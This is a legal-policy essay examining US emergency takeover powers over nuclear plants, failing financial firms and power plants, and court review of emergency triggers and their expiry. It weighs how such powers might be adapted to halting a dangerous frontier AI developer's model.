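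The June halt is the best evidence that the government can already get a model off the market within hours in peacetime. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving American customers. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training new models, as long as it kept foreign nationals away from the two models the order named. If a dangerous system never left the company's own data center and only Americans worked on it, Commerce would have no export to control.

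## Which takeover laws are triggered by danger at home instead of an enemy?

In three industries, Congress has let federal officials intervene in a private business because of a danger that begins at home, with no enemy or export involved. They can enter and run a nuclear plant, take over a failing financial firm, or order a power plant to keep operating. Each power has a danger trigger, meaning officials can use it when they find that a facility, a firm or a shortage threatens the public, whatever the cause.

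Congress wrote none of these laws with AI in mind, and none would let the government take over a frontier developer just because its model was dangerous. But they are the closest existing templates for a law that would. The government has used the electricity law so often since 2025 that a court has had to decide what counts as an emergency.

### Nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains two takeover powers with different triggers. Section 108, printed in the U.S. Code as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, applies only when "the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". The several dozen national emergencies now in force do not activate it, because presidents, not Congress, declared them. Congress last declared war in 1942, 12 years before it passed the Act.

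If Congress made such a declaration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors, could suspend any license it had granted. It could also take back a licensed plant's "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, or order the plant to operate, and its staff could enter the plant for either purpose. The commission would have to judge each step necessary for the common defense and security.

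The commission can use Section 186 without a war or a vote in Congress. Most of the section covers revoking licenses, for example when a company breaks the commission's rules. The commission must normally warn the company in writing and give it a chance to comply. But subsection (c), quoted here from FindLaw's *Revocation of licenses*, lets the commission skip the usual procedures in a case it finds to be "of extreme importance" to national defense or to public health and safety. It may then recapture the nuclear material or "enter upon and operate the facility", but must pay just compensation for using the plant.

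Protecting public health and safety is by itself enough to justify a takeover, so an accident or dangerously bad management could trigger one. The section does not specify what evidence the commission needs, and the owner gets a hearing only after the takeover.

The text doesn't make clear whether the commission can take over a plant only when it is revoking the plant's license. In the GovInfo version, the sentence about entering the plant directly follows one about revoked licenses, so an owner could argue that the takeover power is only a part of revocation. The commission could answer that it may act "prior to" the procedures, so it need not have started them. The commission's reading makes more sense in an accident, when going through the procedures first would delay the response.

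The commission appears never to have taken over a plant under section 186. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owner's staff kept control of the damaged reactor while federal experts advised them on site. One reason is that the commission employs inspectors and has no spare crews to run reactors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also order a plant to shut down, which is simpler than taking it over. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. Similarly, if an official were worried about an AI model in training, stopping the training would deal with the immediate danger, while running the company would require researchers the government does not have.

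Section 186 is harder to copy for AI because "recapture" originally meant the government taking back its own property in a crisis. Until 1964 the federal government owned all special nuclear material in the country and only licensed companies to use it. It has never owned a private AI developer's chips or trained models.

### Failing financial firms

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, which deepened a worldwide panic. The next day the government rescued the insurer AIG with public money. Congress disliked both outcomes, so in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it gave the government the power to take over a large failing financial company and close it down in an orderly way.

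More people have to agree to this than to any of the powers described so far. The steps are:

1. **Two boards vote.** The Federal Reserve Board and the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which handles bank failures, must each recommend the takeover in writing. Each needs the votes of two-thirds of its serving members. For a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead. The recommendation has to explain why ordinary bankruptcy would not be suitable.
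2. **The Treasury Secretary makes a determination.** He or she must consult the President and find, among other things, that the company is "in default or in danger of default", that its failure would seriously harm the country's financial stability, and that no viable private alternative exists.
3. **The company answers.** If its board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, which puts the FDIC in charge of the company. The Act protects directors who consent in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors.
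4. **A court reviews a refusal.** If the board objects, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, under the section that the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* reproduces. The petition is secret, and the court has 24 hours.
5. **The FDIC liquidates the company.** It must remove the managers responsible for the failure, and shareholders are paid last, if at all.

The judge can reject the Secretary's determination only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it had no reasonable basis. In that case, the judge must give written reasons and let the Secretary correct and refile the petition immediately. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically, according to the text on FindLaw. The company can appeal, but the liquidation continues in the meantime.

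The judge may also review only two of the Secretary's findings: that the firm is a financial company, and that it is in default or close to it. The judge cannot review the finding that the firm's collapse would endanger the country. Congress evidently thought a judge could check a balance sheet in a day but not second-guess a forecast about the whole economy.

The appointment ends after three years. The FDIC's chair can extend it by a year by certifying to Congress that the extra time is necessary, and by a second year if the Treasury Secretary agrees. Further extensions are possible only to finish lawsuits. Under GovInfo's text, the FDIC and the Secretary can also jointly add a failing subsidiary once the parent company is in receivership, if this would reduce serious harm to the economy and help the liquidation.

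Critics argue that 24 hours is far too short for a company to defend itself against liquidation, especially in secret. Supporters can reply that a financial firm may lose most of its value in a day once its lenders panic, so a longer hearing might leave nothing to save. A group of states challenged Title II as unconstitutional, but in 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their claims because the government had not yet used it on anyone. Regulators still appear not to have used it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, they relied on older laws for insured banks.

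Title II covers only companies that earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities, so it does not apply to an AI developer. Its main test, the risk of financial failure, would also be the wrong one, since a very profitable developer could still be training a dangerous system. Its sequence of decisions would be easier to adapt to AI. Several bodies must agree, at least two of them with expertise in the subject, and a court can still finish its review by the next day.

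### Electricity emergencies

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Secretary direct the owners of power plants to generate or deliver electricity, or to connect to other facilities. The secretary can do this when the United States is at war, or when he determines that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating equipment, or "other causes".

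The energy secretary can act without notice, a hearing or a complaint, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. A company that breaks an environmental law to comply with an order is protected from liability, even if a court later cancels the order. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the Department of Energy may renew it for further 90-day periods as often as it considers necessary. The section sets no time limit for other orders.

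The department issued only 21 orders under this power between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short crises such as hurricanes and heat waves. In the two years up to the autumn of 2026 it issued 61. Some of these also responded to short crises. On October 12, 2026, for example, the department granted a request for a four-day order from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). But it also ordered seven plants to stay available past the dates when their owners had planned to retire them.

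#### The first order to the Campbell plant

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, is 64 years old. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years arranging other sources of power and planning to close the plant on May 31, 2025. State regulators and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states, approved the plan. On May 23, eight days before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered the company and MISO to keep the plant available for 90 days.

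The order required a separate finding by Energy Secretary Chris Wright under section 202(c), because Trump's energy emergency was not its legal basis. Wright found that the region might run short of electricity that summer. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* reports that data centers' demand for power was part of the government's case.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the order in court. Consumers Energy did not fight the order, and joined the lawsuit mainly to protect its right to recover its costs from electricity customers. A frontier developer ordered to stop training would have no captive customers to pay for the delay, so it would probably sue on its own behalf.

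#### What the court decided

The challengers first had to ask the department to reconsider. It did not answer by the deadline, which counted as a refusal, and they went to the federal appeals court in Washington in July 2025. At the hearing on May 15, 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what limited the Secretary's power to foresee a shortage. The government's lawyer replied that an order needed "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order", Inside Climate News reported. The evidence he cited included a report the department wrote after it began issuing the orders.

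In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (September 11, 2026), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel held, in an opinion by Pillard, that an emergency under section 202(c) has two elements. Inadequate electricity must pose a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action, and the Energy Department itself must need to act because the states will not do so in time.

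The panel drew the second element largely from the structure of the Act. States decide which power plants open and close. The two subsections before 202(c) provide for voluntary regional planning and for federal orders that a state or a utility has requested. The panel inferred that Congress meant 202(c) for cases those methods could not handle.

The facts did not support the Campbell order either. The department had relied on a seasonal assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the grid's reliability standards. But the same assessment found that MISO had adequate resources for normal summer peaks, and the department admitted that MISO had bought enough capacity. The panel held that the "mere possibility" of a shortage, without details of its severity or likelihood, did not justify an order. The department had also argued, when refusing to reconsider the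 order, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The panel thought this was even further from an emergency, because ordinary planning deals with such risks.

But it did not require the harm to be imminent. It gave the example of an aging nuclear plant that would probably suffer a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. That could be an emergency if the department had reason to believe the state would not act in time.

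This reasoning could help a government trying to stop a dangerous AI model before its release. The harm might be a year away, but the chance to prevent it might end when the developer published the model. Officials would still need specific evidence about that model, since general worry about AI would closely resemble the five-year forecast. The analogy is limited because the panel was also protecting a field that belongs to the states, and no state has a comparable role in approving AI models.

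The panel decided for itself what "emergency" means. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, connects this to *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. The firm also notes that the department's own regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply". When the department adopted that definition in 1981, it said the section did not let it replace sensible planning by utilities.

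#### The orders continued

The panel set aside only the first Campbell order, which had expired more than a year before the ruling. The department had issued the fifth order three days after the hearing, and the sixth was in force when the panel ruled, so the plant did not have to close.

On the day of the ruling, the department ordered a plant in Centralia, Washington, to remain available for another 90 days. It renewed its orders for plants in Indiana and Colorado later that month. On November 13 it issued the seventh Campbell order, which runs until February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the planned closing date.

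The judges did not forbid new orders, and each new one rests on its own finding, so CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* goes a little far in describing the seventh order as defiance. But the department has not accepted the panel's definition of an emergency, and it has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A coalition led by West Virginia supported the request (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Mehta (2026) reported on November 18 in *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing* that Michigan and the environmental groups opposed it. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision.

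The later orders may have better evidence behind them than the first. For the seventh, the department cited a joint report by federal and industry bodies on the severe cold of early 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). Wright said keeping such plants available had prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups replied that nobody had shown the grid ever needed Campbell to avoid an emergency. Even if Wright is correct about the winter, that doesn't answer the panel's second question, which was why Michigan and MISO couldn't have dealt with it.

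Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). The company wants customers in Michigan and ten other states to pay.

### When officials can renew a temporary order indefinitely

The 90-day Campbell orders have had nearly the same effect as a decision to keep the coal plant open for two years, because the Secretary could renew each one by finding again that an emergency existed. He did not need anyone else's consent, and the law did not require stronger evidence for the seventh order than for the first.

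The short terms also made the orders harder to challenge. Each renewal was legally a new order, so opponents had to start again with another request to the department. In September 2025, they asked it to reconsider the second order, issued in August. The department replied with its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) on January 21, after the second order's 90 days had ended. Courts put challenges to orders for other plants on hold until the first case was decided, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

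Nearly 16 months passed between the first Campbell order and the ruling against it. A similar delay would matter even more to an AI developer. If an official halted a training run for 90 days and renewed the halt four times, competitors might release several newer models before a court decided whether the first halt was lawful, and winning by then would do little for the developer.

Renewal is not always an abuse. The department has issued three successive orders for Unit 4 of the Wagner plant in Maryland, an oil-burning unit that may normally run for only 438 hours a year. PJM asked for the latest renewal, the owner did not object, and the unit may exceed its limit only in defined grid emergencies. PJM had also tried to have the limit changed, but environmental regulators said this would take a long time, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through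 Dec. 31* (2026). These orders come much closer to meeting the panel's test because someone outside the department identified the need and the ordinary procedure was too slow.

Dodd-Frank limits extensions more carefully. The FDIC's chair can grant the first extra year alone but needs the Treasury Secretary's agreement for the second. Congress could similarly let one official impose an AI halt order for a few weeks and require someone else to approve any renewal. The order could still last a year if the danger did, but an official who merely disliked a company couldn't extend it alone.

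Section 202(c) itself would be of little use against a dangerous AI system. The department has already applied it to data centers, letting PJM call on their backup generators for three days in May 2026 to support the grid. It might also help if an AI system attacked power plants, since the Secretary could order other plants to make up the lost electricity. But he could not easily use it to cut off power to a developer whose model might be dangerous. The government would have to fit that danger under "other causes", and the panel read the whole provision to be about the supply of electricity.

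### Comparing the four triggers

| Power | Who makes the finding | What they must find | How fast the government can act | How long the power lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 | Congress, then the NRC | War or national emergency; the step is necessary for defense and security | After Congress votes | While the declared war or emergency lasts |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 186 | The NRC | The case is of extreme importance to defense or to public health and safety | At once, with hearings afterward | No stated limit |
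| Dodd-Frank, Title II | Two expert bodies, then the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President | The firm is failing, its failure would threaten financial stability, and no private solution exists | Within 24 hours of the court petition, if the firm objects | Three years, plus up to two more and time to finish lawsuits |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Secretary | An electricity emergency exists | At once, without notice | 90 days, renewable without limit, if the order conflicts with environmental law; otherwise no stated limit |

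Section 186 would be the easiest to adapt to a fast AI crisis, since it covers public safety directly and lets the government act before a hearing. But "extreme importance" is a vague standard, and the section provides neither an expiry date nor early court review. Title II has better safeguards and is still quick once the boards have voted, but it depends on a danger that experts can measure fairly well in advance. Accountants have long-established ways to judge whether a bank can pay its debts, whereas researchers have no equally accepted way to judge whether an AI model is too dangerous to train.

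### What regulators know before the crisis

The nuclear and banking powers depend on information that the government collects every day. The *Atomic Energy Act* (2025) requires licenses for commercial reactors and for the people who operate their controls. The NRC also stations inspectors at every operating plant. After Three Mile Island, Congress told the NRC to study licensing plant managers and senior company officers as well, according to a note in the U.S. Code. If the commission had to decide whether a plant was an extreme danger to the public, its staff would already know the reactor's design, its safety record and the names of its operators.

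Banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, and federal examiners work inside the largest ones all year. Dodd-Frank also requires the biggest firms to write plans for their own orderly failure. Because regulators already have this information, the two boards could vote on a takeover of a major bank group over a weekend. Some other companies that Title II could cover, such as large investment funds, get much less supervision, so regulators might have to act on less evidence.

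No federal law puts frontier developers under comparable supervision. They do not need a license to train or release a model, nor do they have to admit federal inspectors or report regularly on what their systems can do. Biden's 2023 order would have given the government some of this information, but Trump revoked it. Some developers voluntarily let government scientists test their models, and California requires the largest ones to report serious safety incidents to the state. A federal official deciding whether an unreleased model was dangerous would depend mainly on what the developer chose to disclose or its employees leaked.

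This gap wouldn't necessarily stop the government from acting. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market even though there was no licensing system for AI. But a lack of information makes it harder to tell whether such an action is justified. In the Campbell case, the judges could reject the Secretary's finding partly because the grid's planners had already published their own figures. A judge with 24 hours to review a finding that an AI model was dangerous might have only a classified government memo and the developer's own test results.

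Congress could require regular reporting and inspections without requiring a license for every model. This would cost developers less than a system like the NRC's, and some of the 2026 AI bills already include reporting thresholds. Inspectors would have to be in place well before a crisis, because a team that first arrived at a developer on the day of the emergency would have little chance of understanding the system before the decision was due.

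## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and who decides that it is over?

The official who wants to use an emergency power usually decides first whether the facts satisfy its trigger. A company that disagrees can sue, but its chances depend on what it asks the judge to decide. Suppose the President declares an emergency because foreign spies are trying to steal a new AI model, and then orders the developer to stop offering the model to anyone. The developer could raise three questions:

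1. Are spies really trying to steal the model?
2. Would the shutdown deal with the theft?
3. Does the statute that the President cites let him order a shutdown at all?

Judges defer most on the first question, because the evidence may be secret and a mistake could leave the country vulnerable. They defer least on the third, because interpreting statutes is a court's ordinary work. Their deference on the second falls somewhere in between.

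### Two old cases on deference

During the War of 1812, Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, ignored an order to report for federal service. A court-martial fined him $96. When he didn't pay, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods, and Mott sued to get them back. A 1795 law let the President call out the militia if there was an invasion or "imminent danger of invasion". Mott's lawyers objected that Martin had not claimed such a danger existed.

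In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), Justice Joseph Story held for a unanimous Supreme Court that the decision whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia "belongs exclusively to the President" and binds everyone else. He reasoned that an army could not function if each soldier demanded proof before obeying, and that the proof might expose state secrets. He added a general rule that if a statute lets a person act on his own opinion of certain facts, he is the only judge of whether those facts exist. Story left it to Congress and the voters to check abuses.

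The government still relies on *Martin*, but the case is a poor precedent for taking over a company. Mott was a soldier who disobeyed orders in wartime, which is not what a company does when it objects to losing its data center.

*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) is much closer. In August 1931, Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared that four counties in the East Texas oil field were in a state of insurrection. The actual problem was overproduction, which had caused the price of oil to collapse. Sterling sent in the National Guard, which limited how much oil each well could produce. Several producers sued, and the trial judges found that there had been no insurrection or riot.

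Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, citing *Martin*, accepted that a governor's decision to call out troops was conclusive. But he held that courts decide "the allowable limits of military discretion". Emergency measures had to be honest and directly related to ending the disorder. The governor lost because cutting lawful oil production would not have stopped any violence.

A President who halted an AI company's work would, like Sterling, be controlling private industry on the basis of his own declaration. The company could cite *Sterling* if the halt had little to do with the declared danger. But Sterling was a state governor, and federal judges generally defer more to a President, especially if he says a foreign power is involved.

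### The tariff ruling of 2026

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country. Small businesses and 12 states sued, and in May 2025 the Court of International Trade, a specialized federal court, ruled for them. It held that the tariffs over drug smuggling did not "deal with" the smuggling, as IEEPA requires, because taxing lawful goods only gave the President something to bargain with.

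The appeals court upheld the result on the third question instead, and so did the Supreme Court. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, held six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts did not ask whether the smuggling or the deficits were real emergencies. He noted the government's claim that no court may review a declaration of emergency, but did not rule on it.

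So the Court never examined the trigger. It sent the case the ruling is named after back for dismissal, because the companies had sued in the wrong court, and affirmed the judgment in a companion case. The government has had to refund importers (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*). Other uses of IEEPA survive. The trade court has since let Trump use the Act to end a duty exemption for low-value packages, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

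The ruling would help an AI developer if the President relied on a vague phrase to justify a halt. Roberts and two other justices applied the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. The other three in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary. The main dissent argued for an exception in foreign affairs, but that would be little help to a President in a purely domestic AI crisis.

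Winning on the third question can still take a long time. The lower courts suspended their own rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying for almost nine months after their first victory.

### When the facts are true but the trigger is unmet

On the day he lost in the Supreme Court, Trump announced a new 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days in response to "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. In his proclamation, Trump cited the trade deficit and several related figures.

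On May 7, 2026, the trade court ruled against the President by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026), the judges accepted every factual statement in the proclamation as true. But by "balance-of-payments deficits", Congress in 1974 meant deficits on particular measures of money flowing in and out of the country, and the proclamation did not identify a deficit on any of them, so the trigger was not met.

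Whether a trigger has been met is thus a legal question as well as a factual one. Judges may be reluctant to rule that the President has the facts wrong, but they are much more willing to rule that he has misinterpreted the trigger. This is easier when the trigger is precise enough to give them a standard to apply. The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", so judges have very little to apply, and no court appears to have overturned a declaration under the Act on the ground that there was no emergency.

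The order had little practical effect because it covered only the state of Washington and two private importers. In June an appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff during the appeal, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the parties were still filing arguments around the start of September.

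### What counts as an "invasion"?

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain and deport citizens of a hostile country. It applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the President proclaims it. On March 14, 2025, Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government.

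In April 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that detainees could ask a court to interpret the Act, but did not decide whether an invasion was happening. In September, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, examined whether the trigger had been met. *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) reports that the panel found no declared war, invasion or predatory incursion on the facts the government itself had put forward. The trade court used the same method on the tariffs eight months later.

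The full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's ruling. On August 13, 2026, it dismissed the appeal without deciding what an invasion is. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod explained in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026) that the government had by then deported all three named Venezuelans under ordinary immigration law, so the court had nothing left to grant them.

Judge James Ho agreed with the dismissal but argued that the President should also win on the merits. He reasoned that judges do not ask whether Congress was right to declare war. Because the Act lists invasion beside declared war, he said, a President's proclamation deserves the same respect. The Act also covers threatened invasions, which he thought judges were badly placed to assess.

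Ho's comparison with declared war is weaker than it looks, because a declaration of war is an act of Congress that a judge can verify, while an invasion is an event in the world. If a proclamation is enough to prove an invasion, the President can meet the condition just by issuing one. No other judge joined Ho's opinion, but his approach would matter for takeovers. The wire power in the Communications Act, for example, depends on a proclaimed "threat of war", and a court that followed Ho would not check whether the threat existed.

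### The National Guard in Illinois

On October 4, 2025, Trump took 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service, against the governor's wishes, to protect immigration officers around Chicago. The statute he used applies when a President cannot carry out federal law "with the regular forces".

The government wanted the courts to defer to the President on the facts. In its *Trump v. Illinois Stay Application* (2025), it cited a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, over a similar deployment in Los Angeles. That court had deferred heavily to the President's decision, though it refused to treat it as completely unreviewable. In *Trump v. Illinois Supp. Letter Br* (2025), the government argued that the President should win if he had made even a "colorable assessment", meaning a plausible one, that the condition was met.

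Judge April Perry, the trial judge in Chicago, examined the facts and blocked the National Guard deployment on October 9, calling the administration's perception of events "simply unreliable" (NPR Illinois, *Judge tosses lawsuit over Trump's push to deploy National Guard to Chicago*, 2026). She found no credible evidence that a rebellion threatened Illinois or that Trump was unable to carry out the law there. An appeals court also rejected the claim of rebellion (GBH, 2025).

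In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court refused on December 23 to lift Perry's order, but for a different reason. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably means the military. To meet the trigger, Trump would therefore have to be unable to enforce the law with regular troops in a situation where the law allows troops to enforce it. The government had not identified any law that allowed this in Illinois. The Court expressly declined to say whether courts can review a President's findings. Its interim order addressed only the likely meaning of the trigger, and did not decide whether the facts met it.

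Two of the separate opinions show how the Court might rule if it addressed the question more directly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Trump had not yet made the finding the statute requires, but would have "great discretion" to make it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, saw no basis for rejecting the President's judgment and thought Perry had probably misread the law and the facts.

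Hegseth cancelled the deployment on December 31. The parties dropped the appeal in January, according to Democracy Docket. Perry dismissed the case on April 20, 2026, ruling that she could not protect the state against hypothetical future acts, even though Trump had promised on social media to "come back". If he sends troops again, Illinois would have to file a new lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Dismisses Illinois Suit Over National Guard Mobilization* (2026). He might also use the Insurrection Act, which has its own trigger and which Just Security notes the Court did not rule out.

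### How the government can avoid a ruling

The Fifth Circuit and Judge Perry both dismissed their cases as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer affect the people who had sued. Mootness lets the government test a doubtful trigger and withdraw before a higher court rules on it. The Commerce Department's halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, so a lawsuit by Anthropic to end it would probably have become moot before any appeal. Courts make an exception for brief measures that the government is likely to repeat against the same party, and a claim for money does not usually become moot. But a developer that lost its lead over competitors would find the damage hard to prove.

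How closely courts can review a finding also depends on who makes it. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets judges set aside an agency's arbitrary decisions, does not cover the President. A company that challenges a President's finding must usually show that he exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Judges can examine an agency's evidence much more closely, as they did in ruling on the Energy Secretary's orders to the Campbell coal plant. Congress could therefore get more judicial review by letting a cabinet secretary decide whether a trigger has been met, provided it did not also exempt the decision from review, as it did for export controls.

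### Can a court decide that an emergency is over?

After the First World War, Congress capped rents in Washington, D.C., where war workers had filled the housing. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921 as a temporary measure, and Congress then extended it twice. The owners of the Chastleton, an apartment building, argued that the emergency had passed. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law which depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases". Congress had declared that the emergency continued, but Holmes said a court could not "shut its eyes to an obvious mistake". The Court sent the case back for evidence on what housing conditions in the city had been in 1922.

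*Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948) shows how much discretion officials still have. President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, but Congress used its war powers to pass a new rent law the next summer. The day after the law took effect, a Cleveland landlord demanded rent increases of 40 and 60 percent. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because the war had caused a housing shortage that had not ended. Justice William O. Douglas acknowledged that a war's effects on the economy can last for years, and warned that this reasoning must not override the Constitution's other limits. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but worried that war powers would be permanent if they lasted as long as a war's consequences.

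Under *Woods*, the government could easily argue that an AI emergency was continuing. Anyone who obtains a copy of a dangerous model can keep it for years, so officials could point to a lasting danger long after the first incident. *Chastleton* would help a company only if the danger had plainly gone. It is also a narrow precedent, because Holmes was asking whether the Constitution still allowed the rent law and did not claim a general power to end emergencies that a President has declared.

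### Three ways for a power to end

Because courts so rarely end an emergency, the rules in the statute matter more. The most important is what happens if nobody acts.

| Method | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry by date | The power ends | Section 122 tariffs, after 150 days |
| Annual renewal by the President | The emergency ends | Emergencies under the National Emergencies Act |
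| Repeal by Congress | The power continues | The COVID-19 emergency, ended in 2023 |

An expiry date restrains officials most, but they can look for another legal power to use instead. The Section 122 tariffs were due to end on July 24, 2026, and Wiseman reported eight days earlier that Congress was unlikely to extend them. Trade officials were hurrying to replace them with tariffs under Section 301 of the same law, which has no 150-day limit. The expiry date still had some effect, because Section 301 requires the government to find that a country is trading unfairly. Officials who switch powers must meet the new power's trigger, although that power may last much longer.

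Annual renewal is a weaker limit, because the President who wants to keep the power decides whether to renew it and only has to publish a notice. About half of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list were still in force in mid-2026. The Congressional Research Service, in a report that Roberts cites, finds that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979.

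Those figures show that an annual renewal rarely forces anyone to reconsider. They don't prove that Presidents invent emergencies, because IEEPA sanctions lapse when the emergency behind them ends. A President has to renew the emergency to keep sanctions on, say, a foreign army that is still committing atrocities. The older system was worse. In 1973 a Senate committee found four emergencies in force, including one from the banking crisis of March 1933.

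Repeal is the weakest way to end an emergency, because the President can veto it. Congress appears to have ended only one emergency this way, the one over COVID-19. The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines for a vote, counted in calendar days, but the House has avoided voting. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that no day in the rest of the year's session would count as a calendar day for a resolution to end an emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs, so the deadline never arrived.

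### Who should decide?

#### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter system in *The Emergency Constitution*, an article he published in 2004 after the September 11 attacks. The President could act alone for a week or two. After that, his emergency powers would lapse unless Congress voted to continue them, and each vote would be harder to win:

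- a simple majority for the first two months;
- 60 percent for the next two months;
- 70 percent for the two months after that;
- 80 percent for every two months from then on.

Ackerman expected Congress to support a President immediately after an attack, when the government most needs to act quickly. The rising thresholds would then stop a temporary measure from becoming normal, because after about half a year 21 senators could end the emergency. He would also give the opposition party control of the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the President's allies could not hide bad news.

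The best reply is that some dangers do not lessen as the months pass. Ackerman was thinking mainly of terrorist attacks and the power to detain suspects. If criminals had stolen an AI model that could disable hospitals, the danger might be greater in the eighth month than in the first. A fifth of one chamber could then end measures that everyone else thought essential, or demand unrelated favors in exchange for its votes.

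Ackerman can answer that Congress would have six months to pass an ordinary law, which needs no 80 percent majority. That is a good answer if Congress can agree on one, though the President could veto it and a minority of senators could block it. The answer is more convincing for a power to seize a company, which should be temporary, than for a duty to report incidents.

#### Posner and Vermeule's defense of the executive

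Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, take nearly the opposite view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that security and liberty often conflict, and that in an emergency the executive is best placed to balance them because it has secret information and can act within hours. Judges know less and are no less likely to panic, so their review adds delay without improving decisions. On this view, courts and Congress should defer until the emergency has passed. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they add that elections and public opinion restrain Presidents more than statutes do.

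This argument assumes that the government knows more than anyone else. That is plausible for a terrorist plot, where the evidence comes from spies and intercepted messages. In an AI crisis, the developer may know far more about its system than the President does, and no federal law gives the government regular access to that information. Public opinion is also a weak restraint on an order against one company, since few voters would notice what the company had lost. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a reminder that officials may have other motives, such as punishing a critic.

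Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that a judge would know even less about the model than the President, but that is a better argument for involving technical experts than for leaving the decision to the President alone. Speed also matters much less after the first few days, so even if a President needs to act alone at first, he does not need to decide alone, three months later, whether the order should continue.

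#### Approval by Congress within 30 days

Under the main reform bills, an emergency would end, rather than continue, if Congress did nothing. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee of Utah first introduced in 2019, would end a declared emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to approve it, and would then require another vote every year. The President could not prolong the emergency by vetoing a resolution, because he would need Congress to pass one. The House could not prolong it with its calendar trick either, because the emergency would expire without a vote. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

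A closely divided Congress could deadlock and let a necessary power lapse, as critics worry. The bill reduces that risk by guaranteeing a quick vote that senators cannot filibuster. A company under an emergency order might still try to delay for a month and hope that the vote fails.

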